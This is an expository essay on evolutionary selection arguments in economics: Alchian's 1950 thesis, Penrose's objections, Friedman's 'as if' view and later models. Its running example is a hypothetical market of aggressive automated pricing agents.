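# Deliberate Engineering and Blind Variation in Selection Arguments about Firms and Algorithms

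## The question and its basic terms

A selection argument explains a population's traits by which of its members survive and grow, not by what they or their makers intend. Biologists explain organisms this way. Economists have applied the same reasoning to firms since about 1950, and some writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to computer programs. Critics have objected for almost as long that managers and engineers, unlike genes, make changes on purpose and with some foresight, so reasoning that works for genes may fail for firms and programs.

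Suppose every large online seller in a market lets a program, called a pricing agent, set its prices. Each agent is aggressive. When a rival undercuts it, it immediately lowers its own price and keeps selling at a loss until the rival gives way. Perhaps sellers with milder agents lost their customers and closed. Or perhaps engineers at each firm trained the agents to behave this way, because they expected it to be profitable or because a manager had asked for it.

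Both explanations fit what an observer sees today, but they support different predictions. If the milder sellers failed because they were mild, a newcomer with a mild agent should fail too, and the aggression should last as long as market conditions stay the same, whatever people at the surviving firms would prefer. If engineers made the agents aggressive, new instructions could remove the aggression next week, and nobody yet knows whether a mild agent would lose money. Both explanations can also be true. Engineers may train aggressive agents because they watched milder ones ruin their owners, in which case someone who knew only about the bankruptcies would still predict correctly.

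### Variation, selection and retention

Variation is the differences among the members of a population, including new ones that keep appearing. Selection occurs when some variants last longer or multiply faster than others because of how they differ. Retention is whatever preserves and copies a variant. In organisms, this is done by genes. In firms, it is done by routines, the regular ways of doing things that a firm keeps over time and that others may copy. In a trained program, it is done by the saved weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. The survival criterion is the property that determines which variants persist, which for firms might be realized profit.

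Selection does not require life or purpose. In *Variations in Variation and Selection*, Bickhard and Campbell (2003) give the example of loose gravel, which collects at the edges of a road because passing tyres disturb the stones everywhere else. No stone has any tendency to move towards the edges. To explain the pattern, we need to know where stones stay put, but hardly anything about how they got there.

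Gravel has no offspring, however, so nothing builds on an earlier success. For populations whose members reproduce, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. As Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, framed them, they are:

1. Variation: individuals in the population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
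2. Differential fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: the contribution that parents make to future generations correlates with the contribution that their offspring make.

The population will evolve as long as all three conditions hold. Heredity is the easiest one to overlook in the pricing case. If successful sellers neither keep their agents nor pass them on, we can infer little about next year's agents from this year's bankruptcies.

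Selection does not require competition for a scarce resource. Lewontin points out that two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Aggressive sellers could likewise come to dominate a growing market without driving anyone out of business.

A variant's fitness depends on its surroundings. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments on RNA, a molecule that can serve as a template for copying itself. In the presence of a chemical inhibitor, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double in quantity, and a mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. The mutant's advantage depended entirely on the inhibitor, and an aggressive agent's advantage could similarly depend on some feature of the market, such as how quickly customers switch sellers.

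The conditions also apply at several levels at once, sometimes with opposite results. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but an organism that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Similarly, if a firm tests many pricing agents and keeps whichever makes the most sales, the agent it keeps could bankrupt the firm.

The three conditions do not specify where new variants come from, or who or what selects among them. Lewontin also left the mechanism of inheritance open, allowing for cultural as well as genetic inheritance. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions can therefore hold even where intelligent people supply the variants and set every criterion of choice. They think that many markets qualify, since products differ, new products descend from older ones, and consumers'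 purchases let some lines flourish while others die out. The presence of purposeful managers therefore does not rule out selection, but the three conditions alone do not show which traits will win.

### What "blind" means

The standard term for variation without foresight comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed in 1960 that all gains in knowledge rest on "blind variation and selective retention". His last paper, published posthumously in Evolution and Cognition (1997), reprints the central passage, in which he argued that real gains come from explorations that are "beyond the limits of foresight or prescience, and in this sense blind." In his account, the trials that succeeded were as blind in origin as those that failed, and the environment determined which succeeded. A variant is blind in Campbell's sense if its appearance is uncorrelated with whether it will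 succeed.

That is a weaker requirement than randomness. The psychologist Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, who had earlier equated the two himself, now grants that Campbell never required variations to be random. He adds that Campbell offered examples and a few criteria in place of a precise definition. The philosopher Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, supplies one from biology, with a formula that she takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Applied to pricing agents, it runs as follows. Let *u* be the probability that a mild agent gives way to an aggressive one in the next version, and *v* the probability of the opposite change. Let *w* stand for fitness. Variation is directed if

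*u* > *v*, and *u* > *v* because *w*(aggressive) > *w*(mild).

Otherwise it is undirected, which is what biologists mean by "blind". The word "because" is needed, since *u* can exceed *v* for reasons unrelated to profit. Suppose that the software most sellers use happens to have aggressive default settings. Then *u* exceeds *v*, and aggressive agents may even be the more profitable ones, but the variation is still blind, because the defaults would have been the same even if they had been ruinous. Mutation is blind in the same sense, since its rate differs across the genome and rises under ultraviolet light, but the chance of a particular mutation does not depend on whether it would help the organism. A correlation between what firms try and what is profitable is therefore evidence of direction, but it can also arise by coincidence.

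Kronfeldner faults Campbell for blurring this point in 1960, when he wrote that correct trials are no more likely than incorrect ones, as if blindness required equal odds. Campbell later tried the word "unjustified" for any variant whose worth its author does not know in advance. This term is much broader than "undirected", which applies only when expected success has no influence on what people propose. "Unjustified" applies unless that influence is complete and infallible. If an engineer's changes work seven times in ten because she understands the market, her variation is directed if blind means "undirected", but blind if it means "unjustified".

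Some of the disagreement over blindness is therefore about what the word means. The narrower meaning is more useful for firms and programs, because managers are rarely certain that a decision will succeed, and the wider meaning would make almost every business decision blind. Directed variation here means new variants that arise because a person or process predicts they will succeed, even if the prediction is wrong.

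Foresight comes in degrees. Simonton measures how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that it comes to mind at the outset, how useful it proves, and how much its author knew about that usefulness beforehand. Suppose an engineer has an even chance of thinking of an aggressive rule at the outset (0.5), the rule does everything she needs (1), and she had only an educated guess that it would (0.5). The product is 0.25. Nobody could confidently estimate these numbers for a real engineer, but the formula shows how an idea can be excellent and still owe little to foresight.

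### Where intelligence can enter

Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, separates selection from what he calls instruction, in which the environment shapes the solution directly. He illustrates the difference with two ways to open a locked door. A person can try ten keys in turn, which is selection, or press a blank into the lock and file it along the marks the lock leaves, which is instruction. The person trying keys uses intelligence only to keep the one that turns, while the locksmith uses it to make the key.

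Designers, meaning managers, engineers or programs that change a firm's or an agent's behaviour on purpose, can likewise intervene at two places. They can propose variants that they expect to succeed (directed variation), and they can decide which variants to keep by a criterion of their own (directed selection). Either can occur without the other. An engineer who generates a thousand pricing rules at random and keeps the one that earns most in simulation is combining blind variation with directed selection. If she instead designs one rule carefully and releases it into a market where nobody decides which sellers survive, only the variation is directed. Customers in that market choose on purpose, but they are choosing bargains and not trying to fill the market with aggressive agents.

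Boudry and Friederich think directed selection matters more than directed variation, because intelligent selectors determine what is selected for even when the variants arise at random. Their main example is dogs. Breeders have produced both meek and vicious breeds, and Lewontin's conditions held in both cases. (Breeding means controlling which variants reproduce and by what criterion. Whether the makers of AI systems do this is now disputed.) The example is persuasive for animals whose mating people control, but less so where there are few variants to choose from, because a selector can keep only what has been proposed. In Cziko's example, a person with ten keys cannot open the door if none of them fits.

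Some cases fall between deliberate engineering and blind variation. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with "methodical" selection, in which breeders have an aim in mind, and then moved to "unconscious" selection, in which people favour certain animals without planning to change the breed. A manager who copies the most profitable competitor's practices without asking why they work seems closer to unconscious selection.

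Training a program can combine instruction with blind variation and selection. Cziko counts backpropagation, the usual method of adjusting a neural network's weights in response to its errors, as instruction because each error indicates the direction of the next adjustment. But a network can get stuck on a poor solution and have to be restarted from new random weights, which Cziko counts as blind variation and selection. So even if an engineer trained the agent to be aggressive, blind variation and selection may have been part of the training.

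Bickhard and Campbell give a more radical answer to anyone who appeals to foresight. They argue that if a process regularly meets some standard and no selection is acting on it now, either it does so by luck or something guided it beforehand. That guidance is itself either lucky or the product of earlier selection. The engineer's skill would then be the product of past trial and error, her own or other people's. They add that this argument concerns a general form of explanation and does not rest on an analogy with biology, so the lack of a counterpart to the gene would not weaken it.

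Even if this account of where skill comes from is right, it does little to settle what pricing agents will be like. An engineer may have learned her trade in a different market, under a different survival criterion, and her proposals may go wrong for that reason. Her proposals may also be so good that no seller ever has to fail. Predictions depend on how well the variants that designers propose today match what survives today.

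### Why economists wanted a selection argument

Economists took up selection because their standard theory of the firm was challenged over how firms set prices. In that theory, called marginal analysis, a firm compares the cost of producing one more unit with the revenue from selling it, and expands production until the two are equal. According to the historian of economics Levallois (2008), in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch argued in 1939 that businessmen instead set prices by a rule of thumb based on the full costs of production. A shoemaker who follows such a rule might add up leather, wages and a share of the rent to get $40 a pair, then add a tenth and charge $44. He does not work out how many more pairs he would sell at $42, as the theory requires.

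A long exchange followed, known as the marginalist controversy. Its best-known clash was between Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup in 1946. As the economist Armen Alchian later summarized it, Lester argued that the theory must be wrong because businessmen do not think in terms of its cost calculations, and Machlup replied that it is right because they do. Both men assumed that whether the theory is right depends on how businessmen think.

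Alchian, whose 1950 paper gave economics its selection argument, called both positions irrelevant. If firms whose prices happen to suit the market prosper and the others close, economists can still use marginal analysis to predict what an industry will look like, even if nobody in it has made the calculation. Levallois records Alchian's condition that competition be intense enough. Economists who relied on the selection argument therefore didn't have to show that managers calculate correctly, but they did have to show that markets remove the firms that get it wrong.

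### Three points of disagreement

Defenders and critics of selection arguments mostly accept that managers and engineers act on purpose. They disagree about three further questions, and the example of the pricing agents shows why each matters.

Do firms and programs keep their traits long enough for selection to act on them? If each seller retrains its pricing agent every week, a seller that goes bankrupt in December may have lost money because of an agent it discarded in June. Its closure then removes a firm from the market but not a way of setting prices.

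The question is whether designers can foresee what their changes will do. If engineers' guesses about pricing are no better than chance, their purposes don't affect the pattern of variation, and an economist may treat the variants as blind however much thought went into them. If the guesses are good, every seller might adopt the profitable rule before any of them fails.

Designers may not want the traits that help a firm or a program survive. A manager may know that an aggressive agent would earn more, but choose a mild one because she dislikes price wars or fears the regulator. Her foresight then doesn't tell us which agent she will install. Whether mild agents last depends on how much profit she can give up before her firm closes.

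## The case that markets select whatever managers intend

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Alchian started his selection argument from the claim that managers cannot follow the instruction to maximize profit when the future is uncertain. Firms nevertheless survive or close according to the profits they actually make, so an economist can predict the survivors without knowing anyone's motives.

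### Why managers cannot simply maximize profit

Suppose a seller must choose between two pricing agents. The mild one will earn between $0.8 million and $1.2 million next year. The aggressive one could earn $4 million if rivals give way quickly or lose $2 million if they fight, and its average over all the possibilities is $1.2 million. Nobody can say which choice maximizes profit until the year is over, because the mild agent does better in some possible futures and worse in others. Alchian, who credited the point to the economist Gerhard Tintner, called it nonsensical to ask. He defined uncertainty as a situation in which each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges for different actions overlap.

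Alchian argued that a seller who simply picks the agent with the higher average ignores the spread of possible outcomes, which is where the uncertainty lies. A seller with only $1 million in the bank has good reason to care about a possible loss of $2 million. Alchian called profit maximization "meaningless", but his point is narrower than that word suggests. He accepted that someone with a settled way of ranking whole ranges of outcomes could choose the best range. Managers can therefore have sensible policies, even though they cannot pick in advance the action that will turn out to earn the most.

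Alchian had met this problem in practice. Levallois traces Alchian's interest in uncertainty to his time at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, where he studied the production of 22 types of wartime aircraft. Contractors used a standard curve to predict how much labour each further aircraft would need. Alchian found that its predictions for a run of 1,000 aircraft were off by an average of 25 per cent. An error that large makes it impossible to tell which of two designs is cheaper if their predicted costs differ by a tenth.

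### Survival depends on results

A firm that keeps losing money closes, whatever its managers intend. Alchian therefore took realized positive profit as the criterion for survival, and he stressed that this is a weaker requirement than maximum profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race at a jog if everyone else is slower. A seller whose agent sets poor prices can prosper for years if its competitors' agents do worse.

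Profits and losses determine which firms survive, whether their managers reason carefully or set prices by astrology. Alchian compared the survivors to the leaves on the sunny side of a building, which grew faster because they happened to get more sun, even though the plant seems to have reached for the light. Similarly, firms that seem to have adapted to their environment may be firms that the environment has "adopted". In a footnote, he warned against "Lysenkoism", the mistake of taking such a pattern as proof that the survivors changed to suit their surroundings.

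### What an economist can predict

In Alchian's best-known example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago, each on a road picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and only an economist knows which. She can predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, because everyone else will have run out of fuel. A late observer might credit the remaining travellers with foresight, though they chose at random. If the petrol supply then moves to another road, travellers stranded there can set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed route.

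As with the gravel at the roadside, the economist does not need to know why anyone ended up where they did, but she does need enough variety among the travellers for somebody to be on the right road, and drivers who stay on the road they chose. The example fits the argument better than real markets do in one respect, because stranded drivers can wait in their cars, whereas a bankrupt firm has usually sold its machines and dismissed its staff. When a market changes, the newly favoured kind of firm has to come from newcomers or from the few such firms that have survived.

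Another of Alchian's examples bears on the dispute between Lester and Machlup over whether businessmen calculate as the theory requires. In it, wages rise, and every businessman tells an interviewer that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Suppose, for illustration, that half the firms in an industry use eight workers and two machines each, and the other half use five workers and five machines. A worker and a machine each cost $100 a day, so every firm spends $1,000 a day, and each takes in $1,200. When the daily wage rises to $130, the labour-heavy firms spend $1,240 and lose $40 a day, while the others spend $1,150 and still make $50. Once the labour-heavy firms have closed, the average across firms has fallen from 2.5 workers per machine to 1, although no firm has changed its mix of workers and machines.

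Marginal analysis predicts the same change, because it implies that firms will use less labour per machine when labour becomes more expensive. The businessmen answered the interviewer truthfully, but their answers are not evidence against the theory, and Alchian concluded that questionnaires of the kind then in use could not test it. However, the theory predicts only the direction of change across the population, not what any particular firm will do. If the ideal number of workers per machine were 0.7 and no firm had tried it, selection among these firms would never reveal it.

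### How long luck can last

Alchian used a thought experiment from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that a firm's survival for generations need not be evidence of skill. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day. The first toss puts one player ahead, and the pair stops when the scores are level again. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so after a thousand.

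These figures are easy to check. For a fair coin, the probability that the scores have not been level at any point in *n* tosses is approximately

√(2/π*n*).

Ten years contain about 105 million tosses, which gives a probability of 0.000078, or about 78 of the million pairs. A thousand years contain a hundred times as many tosses, but the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tosses, so the number of surviving pairs falls only tenfold, to about 8. Alchian's figures are a little high but roughly right.

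Most pairs stop almost at once. Half are level after two tosses, and only about 4,700 of the million last the first day. In the pairs that remain, one player has usually built up a long lead, so these pairs are unlikely to finish soon. A pair that has played for ten years has a 71 per cent chance of lasting another ten, while a new pair has less than one chance in ten thousand of lasting ten. Someone who saw only those two numbers might think the old pairs had learned something.

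We can therefore infer little about a firm's skill from its age until we know how many firms started out, and how large, risky and frequent their decisions were. Frequency matters a great deal. If Borel's pairs tossed once a week instead of once a second, about 11,000 of the million would still be playing after a century. Alchian remarked that the real world might even have fewer long-lived firms than a model of pure chance would predict.

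Borel's game also shows a limit to Alchian's argument. The travellers chose their roads by luck, but the road determined who kept moving, so an economist could say in advance what the survivors would have in common. This isn't possible with the coin-tossers, because every pair plays by the same rules with the same kind of coin. Where survival is mostly luck, an economist may be able to estimate how many firms will last, but not what kind they will be. Even if all the surviving sellers in a small market have aggressive pricing agents, that could be an accident.

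### The place of purpose

Alchian left foresight out of these examples to show what selection could do without it, then reintroduced it, saying plainly that businessmen act on purpose. In his view, foresight is sufficient but not necessary for the patterns that economists predict. If managers work out that they should use more machines when labour becomes more expensive, the average number of workers per machine will fall, but it can also fall if no manager works this out.

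Alchian added that deliberate choices may look random across an industry as a whole, because well-informed people disagree when the evidence is thin. A hundred engineers may each study a market carefully and recommend a hundred different prices, and the list may look as if it were picked at random. He wrote only that this can happen, and it requires the engineers' errors to vary widely. If careful study brings most of the recommendations close to the profitable price, or if all the engineers learned the same mistake from the same textbook, the list will not look random.

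Alchian expected managers to copy whoever is doing well when nobody can calculate the best action. He explained rules of thumb, such as the conventional mark-up a shoemaker adds to his costs, as imitations of past success that have become custom. Copying also protects managers, because failure is easier to excuse when they followed convention than when they experimented. It can even produce something new, since a firm that copies a rival badly may acquire a feature the rival lacked, prosper because of it, and become the model for everyone else.

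Alchian matched imitation with heredity, innovation with mutation, and positive profit with natural selection, so in his account retention depends largely on managers watching and copying one another. The economist Edith Penrose soon objected to the parallel on the grounds that managers choose on purpose. Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biological analogy.

Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. It can do so only if they can tell whether each trial succeeded and if every step toward the best policy is an improvement. He compared the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. And if conditions keep changing, a manager cannot tell whether a new policy is better than the old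 one, because he knows only whether the firm is still open, not what the old policy would have earned this year. Any search for a better policy then happens across the industry, as different firms try different things and some turn out to be right.

### Being tried and surviving

Near the end of the article, Alchian separates the probability that firms try a behaviour from the probability that it survives once tried. How common the behaviour becomes depends on both.

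In a hypothetical market of 1,000 sellers, 100 start with aggressive pricing agents and 900 with mild ones. No seller switches agents, and no new sellers enter. Each year, 90 per cent of the sellers with aggressive agents survive, compared with 30 per cent of those with mild ones.

| | Aggressive sellers | Mild sellers | Aggressive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After 1 year | 90 | 270 | 25% |
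| After 2 years | 81 | 81 | 50% |
| After 3 years | 73 | 24 | 75% |

An economist who knew only the survival rates would correctly predict that the aggressive share would rise. If she also predicted that most sellers would be aggressive, she would be wrong after one year and right after three. If no seller had ever tried an aggressive agent, that second prediction would stay wrong. A steady flow of newcomers with mild agents could also keep the aggressive share well below what she would expect from the survival rates.

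Designers influence how likely a behaviour is to be tried, because they decide what firms try. Alchian thought there was much evidence that this probability is related to the behaviour's probability of survival, as it would be if managers had some idea of what works. But he doubted that the connection is close enough for most firms to try the behaviour most likely to survive. He wrote that the actions firms actually try are what count, and that an economist may be "pushing his luck too far" in expecting an industry to converge on what firms with perfect foresight would have chosen.

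This allows for deliberate engineering but gives no way to measure its importance. If foresight had led 900 of the 1,000 sellers to start with aggressive agents, Alchian's prediction would still hold, but selection would have contributed little to the outcome.

### How Enke and Friedman went further

Stephen Enke, a colleague who had urged Alchian to write up his ideas, made a stronger claim in 1951. He argued that if firms compete actively, selection in the long run tends to leave only those that have managed, by luck or skill, "almost or completely, to optimize their position" (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Economists can then predict the industry's total behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize long-run profit.

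For Alchian, a firm survives if it does better than its present rivals, just as a runner can win at a jog if everyone else is slower. Enke sets a higher standard. He in effect assumes that competition never ends and new firms keep entering, so that sooner or later some firm does as well as possible. Better firms expand and prices fall, until only a firm that runs its business almost as well as possible can cover its costs and give its owners a normal return. Enke therefore predicts where an industry will end up, while Alchian was confident only about the direction in which it would move. Enke's claim also requires some firm to hit on the best policy because, as Blume and Easley point out, selection cannot favour a firm that maximizes profit if no such firm exists.

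Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, builds a mathematical model in which Enke's conclusion holds. One firm enters the industry in each period, whether or not it can make a profit. It picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its losses have used up its past profits. In every period there is some chance, however small, that the newcomer has the best technology, faces the best market conditions and produces almost exactly the most profitable quantity. Such firms stay, and each one takes demand from the others until the rest lose money. If firms are tiny relative to the market, entry is cheap and enough time passes, the survivors are almost certain to be firms of this kind, although none of them has tried to maximize anything. The result requires an endless supply of varied newcomers, firms that never change, and costs and tastes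 that stay constant long enough for selection to remove the other firms. Alchian thought that real markets change too much to rely on this last condition.

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's article for the journal that published it, used selection for another purpose in a 1953 essay on the methods of economics. He hypothesized that, under a wide range of circumstances, individual firms behave *as if* they were maximizing their expected returns and knew everything they needed to know about costs and demand. He compared them to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he had worked out the geometry. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory* (Manne and Zywicki, 2014) reproduces the passage in which Friedman allowed that a firm might really be acting from habit or by chance. If its behaviour happens to be consistent with maximizing returns, it prospers and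 gains resources to expand; otherwise it loses resources and can carry on only with outside help. Friedman concluded that, given natural selection, economists can accept the hypothesis largely because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival".

Friedman claims more about firms than Alchian did. Alchian made predictions about populations and wrote that economists need not suppose that each firm acts as if it used their diagrams, whereas Friedman's hypothesis describes individual firms. Friedman also replaced positive profit with maximum expected returns, and he did not restrict the claim, as Enke had, to the long run in industries with active competition. Alchian offered selection as an alternative to assuming profit maximization, but Friedman used it as a reason to trust that assumption. Vromen (2011) observes in *Allusions to Evolution* that Alchian had warned economists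 against overconfidence on exactly these grounds.

Friedman's conclusion depends on whether maximization accurately summarizes the conditions for survival. If a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, maximization overstates what survival requires. His remark about expansion partly answers this objection, because a firm that earns more can grow faster and may come to dominate an industry in which less profitable firms also survive. But that takes time, and as the economist Sidney Winter later objected, it works only if firms keep behaving the same way as they grow.

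Later economists often attributed Friedman's view to Alchian. Kay (1995), in *Alchian and 'the Alchian thesis'*, complained that Alchian had "carefully and clearly rejected" the "Alchian thesis" that natural selection produces profit-maximizing firms. Most of Alchian's text supports Kay, although Alchian did write that survival conditions may push the surviving firms towards an optimum that none of them can know. Levallois goes further in that direction and reads Alchian as expecting an industry of maximizing firms.

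On Econlib in 2021, Rosolino Candela gave an example of what people can miss when they rely on the as-if reading. General Electric gave its chief executive John Flannery a severance package worth more than $10 million in 2018, after 14 months in which its share price fell by about half. A firm with full knowledge would have hired someone else, but a firm that knows it may choose badly has a reason to agree on such a payment in advance, because it can then dismiss a bad hire quickly and without a lawsuit.

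Building on Alchian and Friedman, Manne and Zywicki argue that if selection is strong enough, even random variation will look purposeful, and a gifted inventor like Steve Jobs may speed up the process without being necessary to it. They infer that odd practices in successful firms, such as heavy bureaucracy, may be more efficient than they look, perhaps because they limit the damage from managers' biases, and that regulators should hesitate to interfere with them. But as with Alchian's coin-tossers, a practice may have survived because the firms that had it were lucky. Even if the practice does help, its survival shows only that it works better than the alternatives firms have tried.

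Mathematical work since the 1950s has weakened Friedman's claim more than Alchian's. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which profits are random and owners decide how much cash to withdraw. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its owners' dividends keeps only a limited reserve, which a long enough run of losses can exhaust. A rule that gives a firm the best chance of surviving therefore differs from the rule that maximizes expected profit.

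In Blume and Easley's own 2002 model, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. If the industry settles down, only profit maximizers remain, but it may never settle down. As firms grow, they change the prices that made them profitable, so the ranking of firms keeps shifting, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. When this happens, an economist can't predict which firms will survive just from knowing which ones the initial prices favour.

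## Penrose's objection that managers choose on purpose

Alchian granted that managers act on purpose, but he thought economists could often predict what an industry would look like without considering those purposes. Edith Penrose replied that ignoring them leaves out the main cause of what firms do. Her article "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (American Economic Review, December 1952) was the first published criticism of his argument. Penrose was then lecturing at Johns Hopkins University, where she had written her doctorate under Fritz Machlup, Lester's opponent in the marginalist controversy. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, quotes the main passages of her article and of the exchange that followed.

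### When an analogy explains something

Penrose accepted analogies that merely brighten a dull analysis, and she called them indispensable to thought. But she required that anyone using an analogy to explain something have some reason to believe that the two series of events have enough in common for the explanation of one to at least partly explain the other.

Calling a price war a storm is only a figure of speech, but an economist who claims that aggressive pricing spreads among sellers the way drug resistance spreads among bacteria is offering an explanation. She needs reason to think that sellers with mild pricing agents disappear as susceptible bacteria do. If sellers adopt aggressive agents because their managers expect them to be profitable, the comparison fails, because bacteria do not become resistant by expecting resistance to help them.

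Penrose thought that biological analogies failed her test because managers choose on purpose. Her test is fair, but a difference between two processes invalidates an explanation only if the explanation depends on the feature that differs. Lewontin's three conditions allow selection to act on firms even if people design every firm. Deliberate choice becomes a problem when it changes which variants appear, how long they last or what it takes to survive.

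### Motives and the origin of new behaviour

Penrose regarded the pursuit of profit as a central cause in any theory of the firm. She argued that economists should drop any biological analogy that cannot accommodate this motive. She added that treating innovations as chance mutations leaves them essentially unexplained, and that they are much easier to understand as deliberate attempts to do something.

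The example of rising wages shows where Penrose is right. When the daily wage rose to $130, the firms with eight workers and two machines closed, and those with five of each survived. Selection explains the change in the industry's average, but not why half the firms had bought so many machines. Perhaps their managers expected labour to become scarce. An economist can ignore this history when predicting next year's average, but has to ask what managers hope to achieve to know whether anyone will try three workers and seven machines.

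In *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, the philosopher Lagueux (1998) draws the stricter conclusion that economists must choose between explaining an outcome by impersonal selection and explaining it by people's intentions. He imagines a university that fills a few posts by a difficult examination. An outsider is surprised at how far the people hired exceed the average, but Darwinian selection isn't needed to explain it, because the candidates worked hard and the committee deliberately picked the best. Markets have no such committee, but entrepreneurs, like the candidates, are trying to succeed.

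That is too strict if both processes are at work. Suppose a third of the labour-heavy firms buy more machines when wages rise, and the rest close. The number of workers per machine falls for both reasons, and an economist can count the firms that did each. Lagueux's argument does rule out defending profit maximization by appealing to selection whenever critics doubt that managers are competent, and to managers' competence whenever critics doubt that selection is strong.

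### Whether the theory needs biology

Alchian answered in the same journal in 1953. He said that his references to biology were "merely expository", and that an early draft had contained none, but readers had urged him to add them. In her rejoinder, Penrose quoted the opening summary of his original article, where he had written that his approach "embodies the principles of biological evolution and natural selection".

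Other evidence about what Alchian had in mind is mixed. In a November 1949 letter to Friedman, which Levallois quotes, Alchian described the article as an attempt to bring the methods of evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics into economics. (Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that derives the temperature and pressure of a gas from the average motion of its molecules, without following any single molecule.) At a conference in 1982, he said he had simply applied the well-known theory of evolution. Levallois suspects that the 1953 reply was partly an easy way out, but he also argues that the theory is statistical at its core, with the biology modelled on the physics.

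If Levallois is right, Alchian could drop the biological analogy and keep his theory. But dropping it does not answer Penrose's complaint about motives, because molecules, like plants, have no purposes. Alchian noted in 1950 that atoms do not know the laws of nature, and that physicists can predict what a gas will do without assuming that each atom has a plan. Physicists can do this because the irregular motions of the molecules average out, but managers' decisions may not. When wages rise, thousands of managers read the same news and may all order machines in the same month.

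Giving up the biology also means giving up genes, which preserve an organism's traits. Alchian did not say clearly what preserves a firm's behaviour, and Levallois notes that Penrose and later critics considered this a serious gap.

### Where competition comes from

Organisms compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can support, but firms do not multiply this way. Someone has to decide to open a new firm or undercut an old one, and Penrose argued that people do this because they want profit. An economist who leaves motives out of her account of the firm therefore brings them back in when she assumes a competitive market. Nothing in a model of random action leads one to expect intense competition. *Giving Marginal Analysis a More Realistic Footing* (Garcia Gojon, 2023) reports that Penrose, in her 1953 rejoinder, called such competition a *deus ex machina*, a device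 brought in from outside to rescue the plot.

Garcia Gojon tests the point with a small model. Two firms each choose one of two inputs or an equal mix, and one of two products or an equal mix. An input's price rises as the firms use more of it, and a product's price falls as they make more of it. Both firms therefore earn the most when together they use equal amounts of the two inputs and make equal amounts of the two products. Each firm has nine options, which makes 81 possible pairs, and 9 of these pairs (11 per cent) give the maximum profit. A firm that loses money closes, and a new firm replaces it and picks an option at random. A firm that at least breaks even repeats its choice for ever.

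Selection removes the loss-makers in this model, but it stops as soon as both firms can survive. The pair ends up at maximum profit in only about one case in six. In the remaining cases, the two firms settle into an outcome that is just good enough for survival.

The result depends on the assumption that no third firm ever enters. Luo's model has the opposite outcome because new firms keep entering. Together, the two models support Penrose, because they show that selection pushes an industry towards the best policy only if challengers keep arriving. Luo assumes that they do, whereas in real markets most challengers are people who hope to make money.

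Alchian can concede this without giving up much, however, because wanting a profit is different from knowing how to make one. A thousand people may open shops hoping to get rich and then set prices no better than if they had picked them at random. Their hopes explain why so many shops opened, but selection may still determine which prices last. Penrose's argument refutes a theory in which managers have no purpose at all, which Alchian had offered only as an extreme case. It also gives economists a reason to check how easily newcomers can enter an industry before relying on selection arguments about it.

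Garcia Gojon goes further than Penrose. Following the economist Ludwig von Mises, he argues that prices result from entrepreneurs' bids, so if entrepreneurs acted at random, profits and losses would be random too and could not reward efficiency. His own model does not support this conclusion. Its firms choose at random, but prices still respond to quantities, so two firms that make the same product from the same single input both lose money.

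### Firms that change their surroundings

Penrose also argued that firms may try to change their environment to suit their purposes instead of adapting to it. In Alchian's Chicago example, a rich traveller could pay for a petrol station on his own road. In the market for pricing agents, a seller with a mild agent might sign its customers to yearly contracts, so that few of them leave when a rival suddenly cuts its price.

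Changing the environment does not require a purpose. Beavers flood valleys, and the firms in Blume and Easley's model alter market prices by growing. Biologists still use selection to explain beavers. But a firm with foresight can change the conditions of survival because it expects to fail otherwise, so an economist who studies only the present conditions may mispredict which firms will survive.

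Neither of Alchian's replies answers this argument. The argument does not depend on biology, and knowing what survives today is little help if a firm is about to change what survives. It matters more in some industries than in others. A small shoemaker cannot do much about the price of leather, but a seller with half the market may be able to change its customers' habits or the law.

### What economists and managers can each know

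Penrose's most awkward objection for Alchian was that if economists can tell which firms will survive, they must know how to make a profit, and managers could surely learn this too. In the Chicago example, any driver who asked the economist would take the road with petrol.

Alchian replied that someone can know the conditions for survival without knowing how to meet them in a particular case. Knowing that the fastest runner will win a race, for example, does not make a runner faster.

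The wage example best supports this reply. Before wages rise, the economist can say only that labour-heavy firms will lose money if the daily wage reaches $130. She can't tell a manager who is about to buy machines whether the wage will reach $130, which he needs to know.

Penrose's argument becomes stronger once wages have risen, because any manager can then work out that a firm with five workers and five machines still makes a profit. But he may be unable to act on this, because his building has no room for three more machines or a contract commits him to eight workers until spring. He also may not know how his rivals run their factories. The manager has to deal with all these obstacles, while the economist can ignore them because she is predicting only the direction in which the industry's average will move.

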